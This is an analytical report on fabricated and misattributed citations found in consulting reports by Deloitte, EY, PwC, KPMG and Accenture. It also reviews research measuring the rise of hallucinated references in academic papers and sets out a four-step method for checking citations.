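Between August 2025 and November 2026, an academic, a local news outlet and GPTZero found false references in reports by Accenture and the other three Big Four firms, Deloitte, EY and PwC. The main differences from most of these cases are that KPMG's sources were mostly real pages under altered titles, and that some of its false claims concerned named organisations that publicly denied them. Deloitte's two cases are arguably more serious, because governments had paid for the reports and meant to use them.

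### Deloitte's welfare review in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had to check whether the underlying software followed the law and the department's policies. It delivered its final report in July 2025, under a contract worth A$440,000.

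Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references without any software. He told Accounting Times that he could tell from the titles alone, because he knew his colleagues' work. On 22 August, a journalist from the Australian Financial Review asked the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations about four of the references. The enquiry appears in *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a set of letters and emails that the department released under freedom-of-information law.

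| Deloitte's reference | What the journalist had found |
|---|---|
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* (2021) | Crawford confirmed that this book does not exist |
| Lisa Burton Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* (2021) | Crawford confirmed that this book does not exist |
| Carolyn Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" (2012) | The article does not appear to exist |
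| Terry Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" (2024) | Carney's real article is called "Automation and conditionality: towards 'virtual' social security?" |

Crawford had written blog posts with similar titles, and a real book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. The Carney reference is most like KPMG's endnotes, since it gives a real article a new title. The article also didn't support the claim it was cited for. Deloitte used it to justify building the software in modules, but according to the journalist, Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

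Deloitte's report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The case, *Amato v Commonwealth*, concerned "robo-debt", an automated scheme that had wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. Deloitte attributed the quotation to "Justice Davis", getting the judge's name wrong.

Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September 2025, which appears in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084* (2025). Shortly before delivering the work, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool called MyAssist to complete citations according to a style guide and to shorten a summary of the Amato case. For the citations, they gave the AI their full source list and drafts. Staff reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors.

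This letter is valuable evidence because firms rarely explain how such errors arose. It supports an idea the NeurIPS board raised about false references in conference papers, that AI can introduce errors when the user only wants a reference formatted. Using AI in a similar way at KPMG could explain the altered titles, but not the claim about UBS.

However, Deloitte's account doesn't fully explain the corrections. If the AI had garbled references from a complete list of real sources, Deloitte could have restored each one from the list. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* quotes Rudge, who found that the corrected report had as many as five to eight new references in place of a single false one. He took this to mean that the original claims had not come from any particular source. Deloitte's reviewers may also have added sources to head off further criticism.

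The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but not to write citations. Deloitte first assured the department that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list, but the invented quotation showed that this was wrong. Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had never told her department that AI was responsible. Deloitte corrected its statement on 12 September, according to HRD.

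Deloitte's corrected report discloses that the firm used AI, but not that AI produced the false references. The new passage mentions Azure OpenAI, and Deloitte's covering letter to the employment department shows that it describes the approved code analysis. Several news outlets misread the passage as an admission that AI had produced the references.

Rishniw asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the contract price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund (Newsday, 2025). The whole contract cost A$440,000, which Raconteur mistakenly gives as the refund. Joanne Gorton, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, apologised in writing on 14 October and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes" (Deloitte, 2025).

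Deloitte maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. It had reissued the report in September after a review under its chief risk officer. Another corrected version replaced that one on 3 February 2026, according to the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page.

GPTZero also examined a Deloitte report and found more than 30 problems among its 141 citations, including 19 hallucinations, according to ThePrint's *PwC latest Big Four firm caught in AI hallucination mess* (2026). ThePrint does not say which report this was, but at 234 pages it can't be the much longer Canadian one. GPTZero also advertises saving "~$5000 per citation", which fits the Australian case because A$97,587 divided by 19 is A$5,136.

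### Deloitte's health plan in Canada

In March 2023, the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte to plan the staffing of its health system. The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023) valued the contract at C$1.1 million, but the cost later rose to about C$1.6 million. The 526-page plan came out in May 2025 and was meant to guide ten years of hiring.

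That November, The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that Deloitte had cited research papers that don't exist. Raconteur puts the number at four or more. According to Fortune, Deloitte used made-up papers in its analysis of which measures were worth their cost, and credited real researchers with papers they had not worked on. CTV News names one of the papers, "The cost-effectiveness of local recruitment and retention strategies for health workers in Canada", which supposedly compared recruiting within the province with recruiting overseas.

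A false reference here could do real damage, since a government short of nurses might partly rely on it in deciding how to recruit them. But four references are very few in a plan of this length, and it is unclear whether any recommendation depended on them.

Deloitte acknowledged that the citations were wrong but stood by the plan, according to Global News' *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*. It had given the same defence in Australia. The defence can be true if staff reached their conclusions first and added references afterwards, but then the client may reasonably ask what the conclusions were based on.

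The consequences were milder than in Australia. Fortune knew of no refund when it covered the case. The Independent reported in *Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report* that the province's accounting regulator had opened an investigation after a resident complained. But FIPA, a Canadian freedom of information and privacy advocacy group, later reported that the regulator would not investigate Deloitte.

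### EY Canada's report on loyalty fraud

The remaining cases involve free publications. In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes such as airline miles. It named two partners and a senior manager as its authors. GPTZero examined its 27 references in May 2026 and concluded that 16 of them did not exist and another four "may not exist online", according to Raconteur.

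News reports gave different percentages because some counted the four doubtful references as hallucinations. Ghani, writing in an accountancy magazine, put hallucinations at up to 60 percent, which matches the count of 16 without those four. Information Age wrote that nearly three-quarters were hallucinations, which requires counting all 20.

EY's references were much easier to check than KPMG's because EY printed a web address beside each one. GPTZero found that almost all the addresses were broken or fake. One reference credits *Forbes* writer Blake Morgan with an article whose title matches none of hers. Another lists a McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" but links only to McKinsey's home page.

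For several references, GPTZero's published evidence is only that the address returns an error and that no article exists there. That is thin evidence, because publishers move and delete articles, and GPTZero's definition of a vibe citation excludes dead links. However, a member of its team checked the results by hand, and its finding about the McKinsey reference does not depend on a dead link.

GPTZero traced that reference to a blog post on *Financial IT*, a British financial technology site. The post appeared six months before EY's report and lists the same nonexistent McKinsey report in the same words, so EY's authors or their AI tool probably copied a false reference that was already online. If an AI system invented the reference for the blog post, EY's report contains a second-hand hallucination, which is better documented than any second-hand hallucination known to have come from KPMG's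 report.

The blog post also helps explain a contradiction in EY's text. In the executive summary, EY valued all loyalty points worldwide at $200 billion and said that 30–50 percent of them go unused. On page 10, it gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, as the blog post had. If the unused points are worth $200 billion and make up at most half of the total, all points together must be worth at least $400 billion.

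EY was equally careless with other statistics. It wrote that 72 percent of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, but credited the figure to different companies on two pages. GPTZero thinks the figure came from a 2017 survey by a third company, Ipsos. EY also wrote that attacks had risen by 89 percent since 2019, but later gave the same increase for 2018 to 2019.

GPTZero's AI Detector gave a 72 percent chance that AI had written the whole text. The press release about EY called the text "72% AI-generated", which misstates this probability as the share of the text written by AI.

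EY took the report down and said it was reviewing how it came to publish it. It added that the report "was not connected to work for any EY client". By then, more than 60 Australian newspapers had carried a *Canberra Times* article that referred to the report. GPTZero also found that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity cited EY's report in answer to a question about loyalty fraud.

### PwC Middle East and "Citizen Pulse"

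In July 2026, GPTZero published an investigation of four PwC Middle East reports from 2024 to 2026. The reports covered public services, electric and self-driving vehicles, the security of vehicle charging, and AI agents. The Financial Times reviewed the findings, according to *هلاوس الذكاء الاصطناعي تضرب «بي دبليو سي»* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

In the four reports, GPTZero found only four citations that met its definition of a vibe citation. Three cited works that it could not find: a paper about electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh, and one title each credited to the World Economic Forum and *MIT Technology Review*. The fourth gave the wrong authors and date for a real article about a self-driving car crash.

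PwC's larger problem was claim support, as these examples from GPTZero and Al Bayan show:

| What PwC wrote | What it cited | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| China has 13 million charging points | The International Energy Agency's 2025 report on electric vehicles | The agency's figure for public charging points was 3.58 million |
| A chart of "global megatrends" | A statement by the German bus and coach association | It is in German and appears unrelated to the chart |
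| A claim about batteries | A web page about American state laws on packaging | The laws do not concern batteries |
| A JPMorgan project is a success story for AI agents | A teenage blogger with 280 followers | JPMorgan announced the project in 2017 |

GPTZero thinks an AI tool may have confused charging points with electric cars, because 13 million is also the number of electric cars sold in China since 2010. PwC's figure might instead include private chargers, which the 3.58 million figure excludes.

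PwC's JPMorgan example closely resembles KPMG's claim about JR East, because both firms relabelled an older software project to suit a newer sales pitch. JPMorgan had automated the review of commercial loan agreements five years before ChatGPT appeared, but PwC presented this as the work of AI agents.

GPTZero considers PwC's *Transforming Governance* (2025) the worst of the four. The paper promotes "Citizen Pulse", a framework for collecting and analysing the public's views of government services. PwC wrote that the governments of Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. PwC cited the Danish and Australian government portals, the website of a Saudi reform programme, and a press release from the survey company Qualtrics, none of which mentions Citizen Pulse.

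GPTZero concluded that PwC seems to have hallucinated both the product and its four government customers. But it found that PwC Australia had run surveys called Citizen Pulse between 2018 and 2023, so PwC had used the name before. PwC may have confused those surveys with the framework in its report, or used the name loosely for any system that analyses citizens' feedback. GPTZero based its conclusion on the lack of public evidence and did not report asking the four governments.

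One web address in PwC's report on charging security ends with a tag naming ChatGPT as the link's source. Websites use such tags to record where visitors come from. The tag is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find the cited page, most likely by copying the link from an answer, but it does not show that ChatGPT wrote the report.

GPTZero's Paul Esau noted that one report attributes 90 percent of traffic accidents to human error three times in two pages, citing a different source each time. He told the Financial Times that no human would do this, according to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). But several people writing separate passages could repeat a fact without noticing. GPTZero itself found signs of careless human editing, including a repeated paragraph and a missing reference number.

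PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and expected staff to follow its quality controls, but it did not explain the errors. New citations could fix a true claim with a bad source, but they would not be enough to fix the claim about Citizen Pulse if the four governments never used it.

### Accenture's "human error"

Accenture is not one of the Big Four. In November 2026, GPTZero reported 31 hallucinated citations in three papers by people at the firm. Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) breaks down the count:

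| Paper | Flagged | Total citations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture policy paper, 2025 | 15 | 89 | 17% |
| *ContextEcho*, 2026 | 7 | 102 | 7% |
| *Authenticity Debt*, 2026 | 9 | 54 | 17% |
| All three | 31 | 245 | 13% |

Only the agriculture paper was an Accenture publication, produced by the firm's African arm with IE University in Spain. Accenture researchers wrote the other two and posted them on arXiv, where scientists share papers before peer review. GPTZero acknowledges this difference, but a combined total of 31 does not show it.

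The total also mixes sources that apparently do not exist with real ones cited with a wrong title, author or date. Tech Times UK calls the 31 sources "fake" in its headline, but the article says nobody has shown that all of them are nonexistent.

The Financial Times examined the agriculture paper and found factual errors too. According to Sina's *埃森哲被指发布充斥AI幻觉论文，曾裁员不会用AI员工* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, these included case studies that do not seem to exist. In one passage, the writers claimed that AI had improved the detection of a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador to 99.1 percent accuracy, but GPTZero found the cited study was about cocoa in Africa.

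Accenture told the Financial Times that its review had found "human error" and "no evidence" of AI hallucinations, but would not explain how it had reached this conclusion. It promised to correct and republish the paper. IE University said its authors were checking the sources and data.

Accenture could be right that the errors were human. A person can attach a study to the wrong continent, and wrong dates and authors were common before AI. But a search that finds no evidence of AI use is convincing only if it would probably have found some had AI been used. Accenture could have looked at drafts, interviewed the authors or checked records from its AI tools, and some of these checks would reveal much more than others. "Human error" could also describe someone's failure to check an AI tool's output, although Accenture's denial of hallucinations suggests it meant something else.

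### The cases side by side

| Firm | Document | Who found the errors | Main findings | Firm's explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Welfare review for the government | Christopher Rudge | Nonexistent books and articles, invented court quotation | AI used for citations and a case summary | Partial refund, apology, two corrected versions |
| Deloitte Canada | Health staffing plan for a province | The Independent | At least four nonexistent papers | Admitted AI was involved | Stood by its recommendations; no known refund |
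| EY Canada | Free report on loyalty fraud | GPTZero | 16 of 27 sources judged nonexistent | None; said it was reviewing the matter | Withdrawn |
| KPMG International | Free report on customer service and AI | GPTZero and the Financial Times | 28 of 45 references altered, false claims about companies | None; said it was investigating | Withdrawn |
| PwC Middle East | Four free reports | GPTZero | Four vibe citations, many unsupported claims | None | Some citations updated |
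| Accenture | One joint policy paper and two research papers | GPTZero | 31 of 245 citations flagged | "Human error" in the policy paper | Policy paper to be corrected and republished |

These numbers can't be used to rank the firms. EY's 16 are sources that GPTZero thinks do not exist, while KPMG's 28 are mostly real pages with altered titles. PwC has only four, but GPTZero counted strictly and left out an academic paper that PwC had attributed to the wrong journal. The figure for Deloitte Canada is a minimum.

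The firms' replies reveal little about the causes, partly because they are so alike. KPMG "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously", EY Canada "takes the accuracy of all the content we publish seriously", and PwC Middle East "takes the accuracy of our published research seriously". Each firm also mentioned its commitment to responsible AI or its guidelines for using AI. Deloitte Australia gave a much fuller explanation, but it had to answer to two government departments, one of them its client, and much of the explanation became public only through freedom-of-information requests.

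The Australian department could demand the final instalment back because it had paid for work of a professional standard. Readers of a free report have no contract with the firm, so the firm decides what to do about errors. KPMG and EY deleted their reports, while PwC and Accenture chose to correct theirs.

### What sets KPMG apart

The errors in KPMG's references are harder to spot than those in EY's or Deloitte's. EY's links mostly led to error pages, and an expert like Rudge could recognise Deloitte's invented books from their titles. Someone who searched for KPMG's sources would often have found a real page about the right company, and might have stopped there without checking whether it supported the claim.

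KPMG's case also has the strongest evidence that a firm's claims were false, as well as its references. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways both rejected KPMG's descriptions of their systems. In Deloitte's case, Crawford denied writing two of the cited books, which proved those references false but did not settle whether the sentences citing them were true. Citizen Pulse is otherwise the closest parallel to KPMG's case studies, but GPTZero could say only that it found no evidence of the four customers.

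The evidence that AI caused the errors is weaker for KPMG than for Deloitte Australia, which admitted that AI had introduced errors, or for PwC, which left ChatGPT's name in a web address.

*Total Experience* was a global report that KPMG's national firms then published in local editions. By contrast, national or regional firms produced the faulty reports at Deloitte, EY and PwC, and Accenture's policy paper came from its African arm.

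### Why the cases give no error rate

The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) reports that GPTZero or others had caught the other three Big Four firms before PwC. GPTZero calls the findings an "industry-wide pattern", but the cases show only that the problem occurs at several large firms, not how common it is.

GPTZero chose which results of its automated search to publish. Its articles on EY, KPMG and PwC do not say how many reports it scanned or how many passed. Its investigations of EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture cover nine documents, which would be 10 percent of the total if it had scanned 90 reports, but 0.1 percent if it had scanned 9,000. The true share of faulty reports could be higher in either case, because GPTZero may have found others that it has not published.

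Finding at least one bad report at each of the Big Four is also less surprising than it sounds, because these firms publish so much. Suppose that one report in 100 has serious citation errors, and that each firm has published 300 reports. These numbers are invented for illustration. If errors occur independently, the chance that a given firm has at least one bad report is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

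If each firm has about a 95 percent chance of having at least one bad report, the chance that all four do is about 82 percent. A thorough search would therefore probably find a bad report at every firm, even if 99 percent of their reports were sound.

The way GPTZero selects reports also undermines one of its conclusions about PwC, that the four reports show a correlation between hallucinated citations, high AI-detection scores and fabricated claims. GPTZero chose all four because its citation checker had flagged them. To establish a correlation, it would also need to check whether reports with sound citations had lower AI scores and fewer false claims.

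Deloitte's two cases did not come from GPTZero's scans, so they are independent evidence that the problem is real. But most client reports stay private, and outsiders could check these two only because governments had published them. The cases therefore don't show that Deloitte is more careless with client work than its rivals. Public attention also affects which errors are found. The Independent found the errors in Deloitte's plan soon after a scandal over false sources in the Education Accord, another of the province's policy papers.

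More cases seem likely, given how widely consulting firms use AI. In an early 2026 survey by the Management Consultancies Association, a British trade body whose members include the Big Four, 76 percent of firms said they used AI for research and about two-thirds said they used it for writing, according to Raconteur. But those figures don't measure how often staff fail to check its output.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to take a random sample of consulting reports and apply the same definition of a false citation to each. They would have to check the references and claims by hand, because automated checkers raise false alarms, and publish the results for every report, including those with no errors.

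## Are false citations becoming more common?

False citations are becoming more common in academic publishing. Five studies that each applied one method to several years of papers found more false references in 2025 or 2026 than before, and three of them included years before ChatGPT. GPTZero's warning that hallucinated citations are rising is therefore right about research papers. But estimates of how common they are vary widely between the studies, and nobody appears to have measured the problem in consulting reports.

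### Biomedical papers

The best-known audit appeared in a May 2026 letter to *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at Columbia University's School of Nursing, and four colleagues. They examined nearly 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They found 4,046 references to nonexistent works in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026).

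CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how researchers used software to find fabricated references. Many references in the archive carry an identifier that points to one record in a database. The software retrieved that record and compared it with the details in the reference. When the two did not match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited work. It recorded an error if it found the work under another identifier, and classed the reference as fabricated if it found nothing.

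In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 for papers published between January and mid-February 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one had 18 out of 30.

The rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb sharply in mid-2024. That timing fits the spread of LLMs, because a paper takes months to get from submission to publication. Topaz and colleagues could not establish the cause, though, and they say changes in what the archive indexes may also have contributed, as may paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts. For example, 11 papers in one surgical journal had the same two core authors and contained a total of 15 fabricated references.

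The total of 4,046 could be too high or too low. The team estimated that 91 percent of the references it classed as fabricated really were, so about 360 may be wrongly classed. It did not estimate how many fabricated references the software missed, according to Practical Neurology. The software also skipped the 23 percent of references that had no PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). That group probably includes many fabrications, since a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own.

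Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, called the findings serious but said the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. Retraction Watch reported her comments in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), which misprints the total as 4,406.

### The estimate of 146,932

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three sites where researchers post work before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from a one-in-ten sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. The data run from 2020 to August 2025. The researchers worked in four steps:

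1. They looked up each title in two large catalogues of research, which matched 95.1 percent of the references.
2. They used an LLM to remove references to websites and other non-academic sources and to repair badly extracted titles. That left 1.54 percent unmatched.
3. They searched Google Scholar for the rest, and accepted a reference if the search found the work or several papers citing the same title.
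4. They compared the share still unmatched with the share before LLMs came into wide use, and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

The last step is needed because some references failed to match long before ChatGPT, since catalogues have gaps and software misreads reference lists. For example, if 1 percent of references went unmatched in 2021 and 1.4 percent in 2025 (invented figures), the method would attribute the increase of 0.4 percentage points to hallucination, but it would not identify which references were false.

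By August 2025, the excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which covers social science and law. This came to about 12,700 hallucinated references that month. The figure of 146,932 for all of 2025 is a projection that assumes the trend continued after August, so it is much less precise than it looks. Nearly two-thirds of the August total also comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers scaled up from their sample.

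Zhao and colleagues think their estimate is probably a minimum. They counted only titles that do not exist, so they would miss a real title with invented authors. They could also miss an invented title if several papers had already copied it.

The estimate could still be too high if something else made references harder to match after 2022. For example, the catalogues may not yet include all of the many recent works that papers from 2025 cite. The researchers report that their sensitivity tests gave very similar results. They also found more hallucinated references in the arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). That supports the link with LLMs, although a fast-moving field could have both heavy AI use and many references too new for the catalogues.

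### Rates per paper and per reference

Topaz's team found fabricated references in 0.36 percent of biomedical papers in early 2026. Zhao's team estimated that 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central were hallucinated in August 2025. These percentages are close but not directly comparable, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of references.

The difference is large because a paper in Zhao's PubMed Central sample has about 51 references. If each of 50 references had a 0.27 percent chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that a paper contained at least one would be:

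1 − 0.9973⁵⁰ ≈ 13 percent

False references tend to occur in the same papers, so fewer papers would contain one than if they were spread evenly. The share of papers with at least one would still be far higher than 0.27 percent, the share of references that are false.

Topaz's team reported 51 false references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025. Zhao's rate is equivalent to about 1,400 per 10,000, more than 20 times as many, in papers from the same archive. Part of the gap must come from the references that Topaz's team skipped and from its stricter test, which required evidence against each reference. Zhao's estimate would also include any rise in the share of unmatched references that had another cause. Both studies found that the rate is rising and that the rise steepened in mid-2024, but the actual level remains very uncertain.

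The growth rate also depends on the unit. In the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with fabricated references rose about tenfold, while the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose more than twelvefold. The "12-fold" increase reported in headlines is the second measure, which grew faster because the average number of fabricated references per affected paper also rose.

### Conference papers

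Studies of conferences cover fewer papers, so researchers can check suspicious references by hand. Sakai and colleagues analysed all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Software compared cited titles with research databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers then checked. They counted a reference as hallucinated if they could find no matching work, or if the closest work differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

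They confirmed at least one false reference in 20 papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025. The share of papers affected rose less sharply, from 0.28 to 2.59 percent, because the conferences also grew. The researchers stopped checking a paper after confirming one false reference, so their results don't give a rate per reference. They also checked only references that mentioned arXiv or this group of conferences, so they probably missed some.

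The organisers of ACL 2026, the latest edition of one of the three conferences, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks, according to Badalova and Mayr. That figure can't be added to Sakai's series because the organisers ran their own checks.

In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) covered a longer period, examining 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references. They checked each flagged reference by hand and judged 739 invalid, including 603 they could not trace. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 percent from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61 percent in 2025.

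| Papers | What counts as false | Earlier share of papers | Later share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (Topaz) | The title is in none of four databases | 0.04% in 2023 | 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Computational linguistics (Sakai) | No matching work, or at least two important details wrong | 0.28% in 2024 | 2.59% in 2025 |
| AI and security (Xu) | An untraceable work, or a real one with seriously wrong details | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024 | 1.61% in 2025 |

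Xu's study found the smallest increase, partly because its definition includes many mistakes unrelated to AI. For example, sixteen papers cited a well-known work called AugMix under the same wrong title, which probably came from the "cite" button on a conference website. People produced false references at a steady rate before LLMs, and a broad definition includes these in the starting figure.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) used a much narrower definition in *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. They counted a reference only if repeated searches found no valid match and it contained details they could prove false, such as page numbers that do not exist. They searched computing education papers published since 2021 and confirmed 30 such references, all from 2025 and 2026.

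At one annual conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The number of papers containing them rose more slowly, from 3 to 7. These numbers are too small to give a reliable growth rate.

GPTZero's best-known result in this field comes from a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. As Ansari recounts, the scan found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of the papers (1.1 percent). It covers a single year, so it does not show a trend.

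### Could better detection explain the rise?

Better detection can explain much of the growth in known cases. Few people looked for invented references before 2023, but companies such as GPTZero now search for them automatically. The number of known cases would therefore rise even if authors made no more mistakes than before.

It cannot explain the results of the five studies, because each used the same tools on older and newer papers. If Xu's software could find an untraceable reference in a 2025 paper, it could find one in a 2021 paper too. Sakai's data also support this. The share of papers that the software flagged rose only from 14 to 18 percent between 2024 and 2025, while the share that people confirmed rose ninefold.

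The studies differ in how well they establish what was normal before LLMs:

- Zhao's team had nearly three years of data from before ChatGPT, and the unmatched share was stable throughout.
- Xu's team also started in 2020, but its average for 2020–2024 includes two years in which researchers could already use ChatGPT. The rate barely changed in those years, so this makes little difference.
- Denny's team found no reference that met its definition in papers from 2021 to 2024.
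- Topaz's data begin in January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Authors had written many of that year's papers earlier, so 2023 is a reasonable substitute for a true baseline.
- Sakai's team had no baseline from before LLMs, and can show only a rise between two recent years.

Hand-checking could also introduce bias, because checkers who expect AI errors in recent papers may judge an odd reference from 2025 more harshly than one from 2021. This could exaggerate a small increase, but it is unlikely to produce a ninefold one, especially since Zhao's largely automated method also found a sharp rise.

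A study without a good method can produce an alarming figure that means little. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 survey papers about AI and reported that 17 percent were "phantoms". By İlter's own breakdown, more than three-quarters of these were probably real works whose details the software had garbled when reading the PDF. Only 48 references, under 1 percent of the total, resembled nothing in the databases. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

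İlter also found no upward trend between September 2024 and January 2026, but this is weak evidence against the other studies. The phantom rate varied too much between papers for a sample of 50 to detect a change of a few tenths of a percentage point, and the period began after the sharp rise of mid-2024 had started.

### Court filings

Lawyers have also submitted false citations. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing, according to a New York Times report cited by Zhao and colleagues. Unlike KPMG, the firm named AI as the cause. Even a leading law firm can let such errors through, but a single filing does not show that they are becoming more common.

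Databases of court decisions that mention invented cases also cannot show whether false citations are becoming more common. Their totals grow when more lawyers file false citations, but also when more judges and opposing lawyers check for them. The databases do not record how many filings had no false citations, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate. Measuring a trend would require a random sample of filings from each year, including filings that nobody had complained about.

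### Consulting reports

There appears to be no comparable series for consulting reports. The academic studies cannot substitute for one, because Zhao's team removed non-academic sources and Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. Either method would have excluded nearly all of KPMG's endnotes, which cite company websites and news articles.

Zhao and colleagues expect hallucinations to be more common in government reports and corporate documents than in science, which has good catalogues and several rounds of review. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The run of consulting cases in 2026 does not show that false citations are becoming more common, because GPTZero had only recently begun its series and has published no investigation of consulting reports from before ChatGPT.

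Showing a trend would require a random sample of reports from the same consulting firms in every year since about 2019. Researchers would need to draw the sample from lists made at the time, such as archived copies of the firms' websites, so that it could include withdrawn reports like KPMG's. They would also have to count dead web pages separately from false citations, because older reports cite more pages that have since disappeared. Treating those as false would inflate the counts for early years and could hide a real increase.

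The sample would have to be large. Suppose 1 percent of reports had a fabricated source before ChatGPT and 3 percent do now (these figures are also invented). By a standard formula, researchers would need about 760 reports from each period for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the share had risen to 10 percent, about 100 from each would be enough. Checking flagged references by hand is also slow. Xu's team of 16 took about a month to check 2,530.

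## What checks would have caught the errors, and who must make them?

Comparing KPMG's sources with the report would have revealed most of the errors, and asking UBS would have exposed one of the worst. Checking all 45 references might have taken about 11 hours. Australian government contracts now require some consultants to check what AI produces, but those terms don't cover free marketing reports, where checking is mostly up to the firm that publishes them.

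### A check in four steps

1. Does the source exist? The checker finds it and opens it. Twelve of KPMG's endnotes were too vague for GPTZero to get past this step.
2. Do the details match? The checker compares the title, author, publisher and date with the page itself.
3. Does the source support the claim? The checker looks for each statement in the source, including who did what and whether they have done it yet.
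4. Does the organisation agree? The checker asks the company whether the description is right.

A reference can fail step 2 and pass step 3, or the reverse, so a checker shouldn't stop at the first fault. Three of KPMG's citations show why.

Citation 13 belongs to a case study of the German supermarket chain REWE. The title in the endnote, "Hybrid and Cashless Shopping Innovations", is wrong, but it shares enough words with the real headline for a searcher to find REWE Group's press release, *Four ways to shop* (2024). In the case study, KPMG (2025) described stores where cameras and sensors record what customers pick up so they can pay without queuing. The press release confirms this, and GPTZero marked the claim as supported.

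But KPMG also wrote that customers get "personalized offers generated from their purchase history". The release doesn't mention such offers, and REWE Group says the camera system does not "remember" customers on later visits. REWE could still base offers on purchases stored in its app, but KPMG would need another source for that claim.

Citation 27 has the wrong title too, and it names the customer, Sun Life Philippines, as the author. The real page is Munich Re's *Sun Life Philippines Goes Live with ALLFINANZ SPARK* (2025). It supports nearly everything in KPMG's short case study, including the January launch and the automated underwriting. The page mentions AI once, in a quotation from an executive, and otherwise describes a rules engine, software that applies conditions an insurer has set.

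Neither the announcement nor the case study mentions AI agents, but KPMG introduces this set of case studies by referring to a growing number of organisations "embedding agentic capabilities". The result of step 3 therefore depends on whether the claim is the paragraph or the trend it illustrates. A careful checker would test both, because readers will take the case study as an example of the trend.

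KPMG's case study of the online retailer Hepsiburada cites a Fast Company Middle East article about its rival Trendyol (citation 38). GPTZero suspected a misplaced footnote, but the wording of the case study suggests that KPMG described Hepsiburada using facts about Trendyol. KPMG wrote that Hepsiburada uses AI in "demand forecasting, personalized recommendations, and smart logistics". In the article, Trendyol's chief executive lists managing demand, personalised recommendations and optimised logistics, in the same order. Many online retailers use AI for these things, so the match could be a coincidence. If it isn't, moving the footnote would leave the false description in place.

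| Step | 13: REWE | 27: Sun Life | 38: Hepsiburada |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Source exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Details match | Wrong title | Wrong title and author | Right title, wrong year |
| 3. Source supports the claim | Mostly, but not the personalised offers | The case study, but not the trend towards agentic AI | No, it describes a different company |

Step 4 is for claims that the first three steps can't settle. A company may exaggerate in its own press release, and a source may be out of date by the time someone cites it. The company may also be happy to confirm a flattering description, so its agreement is weaker evidence than its denial.

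### What software would miss

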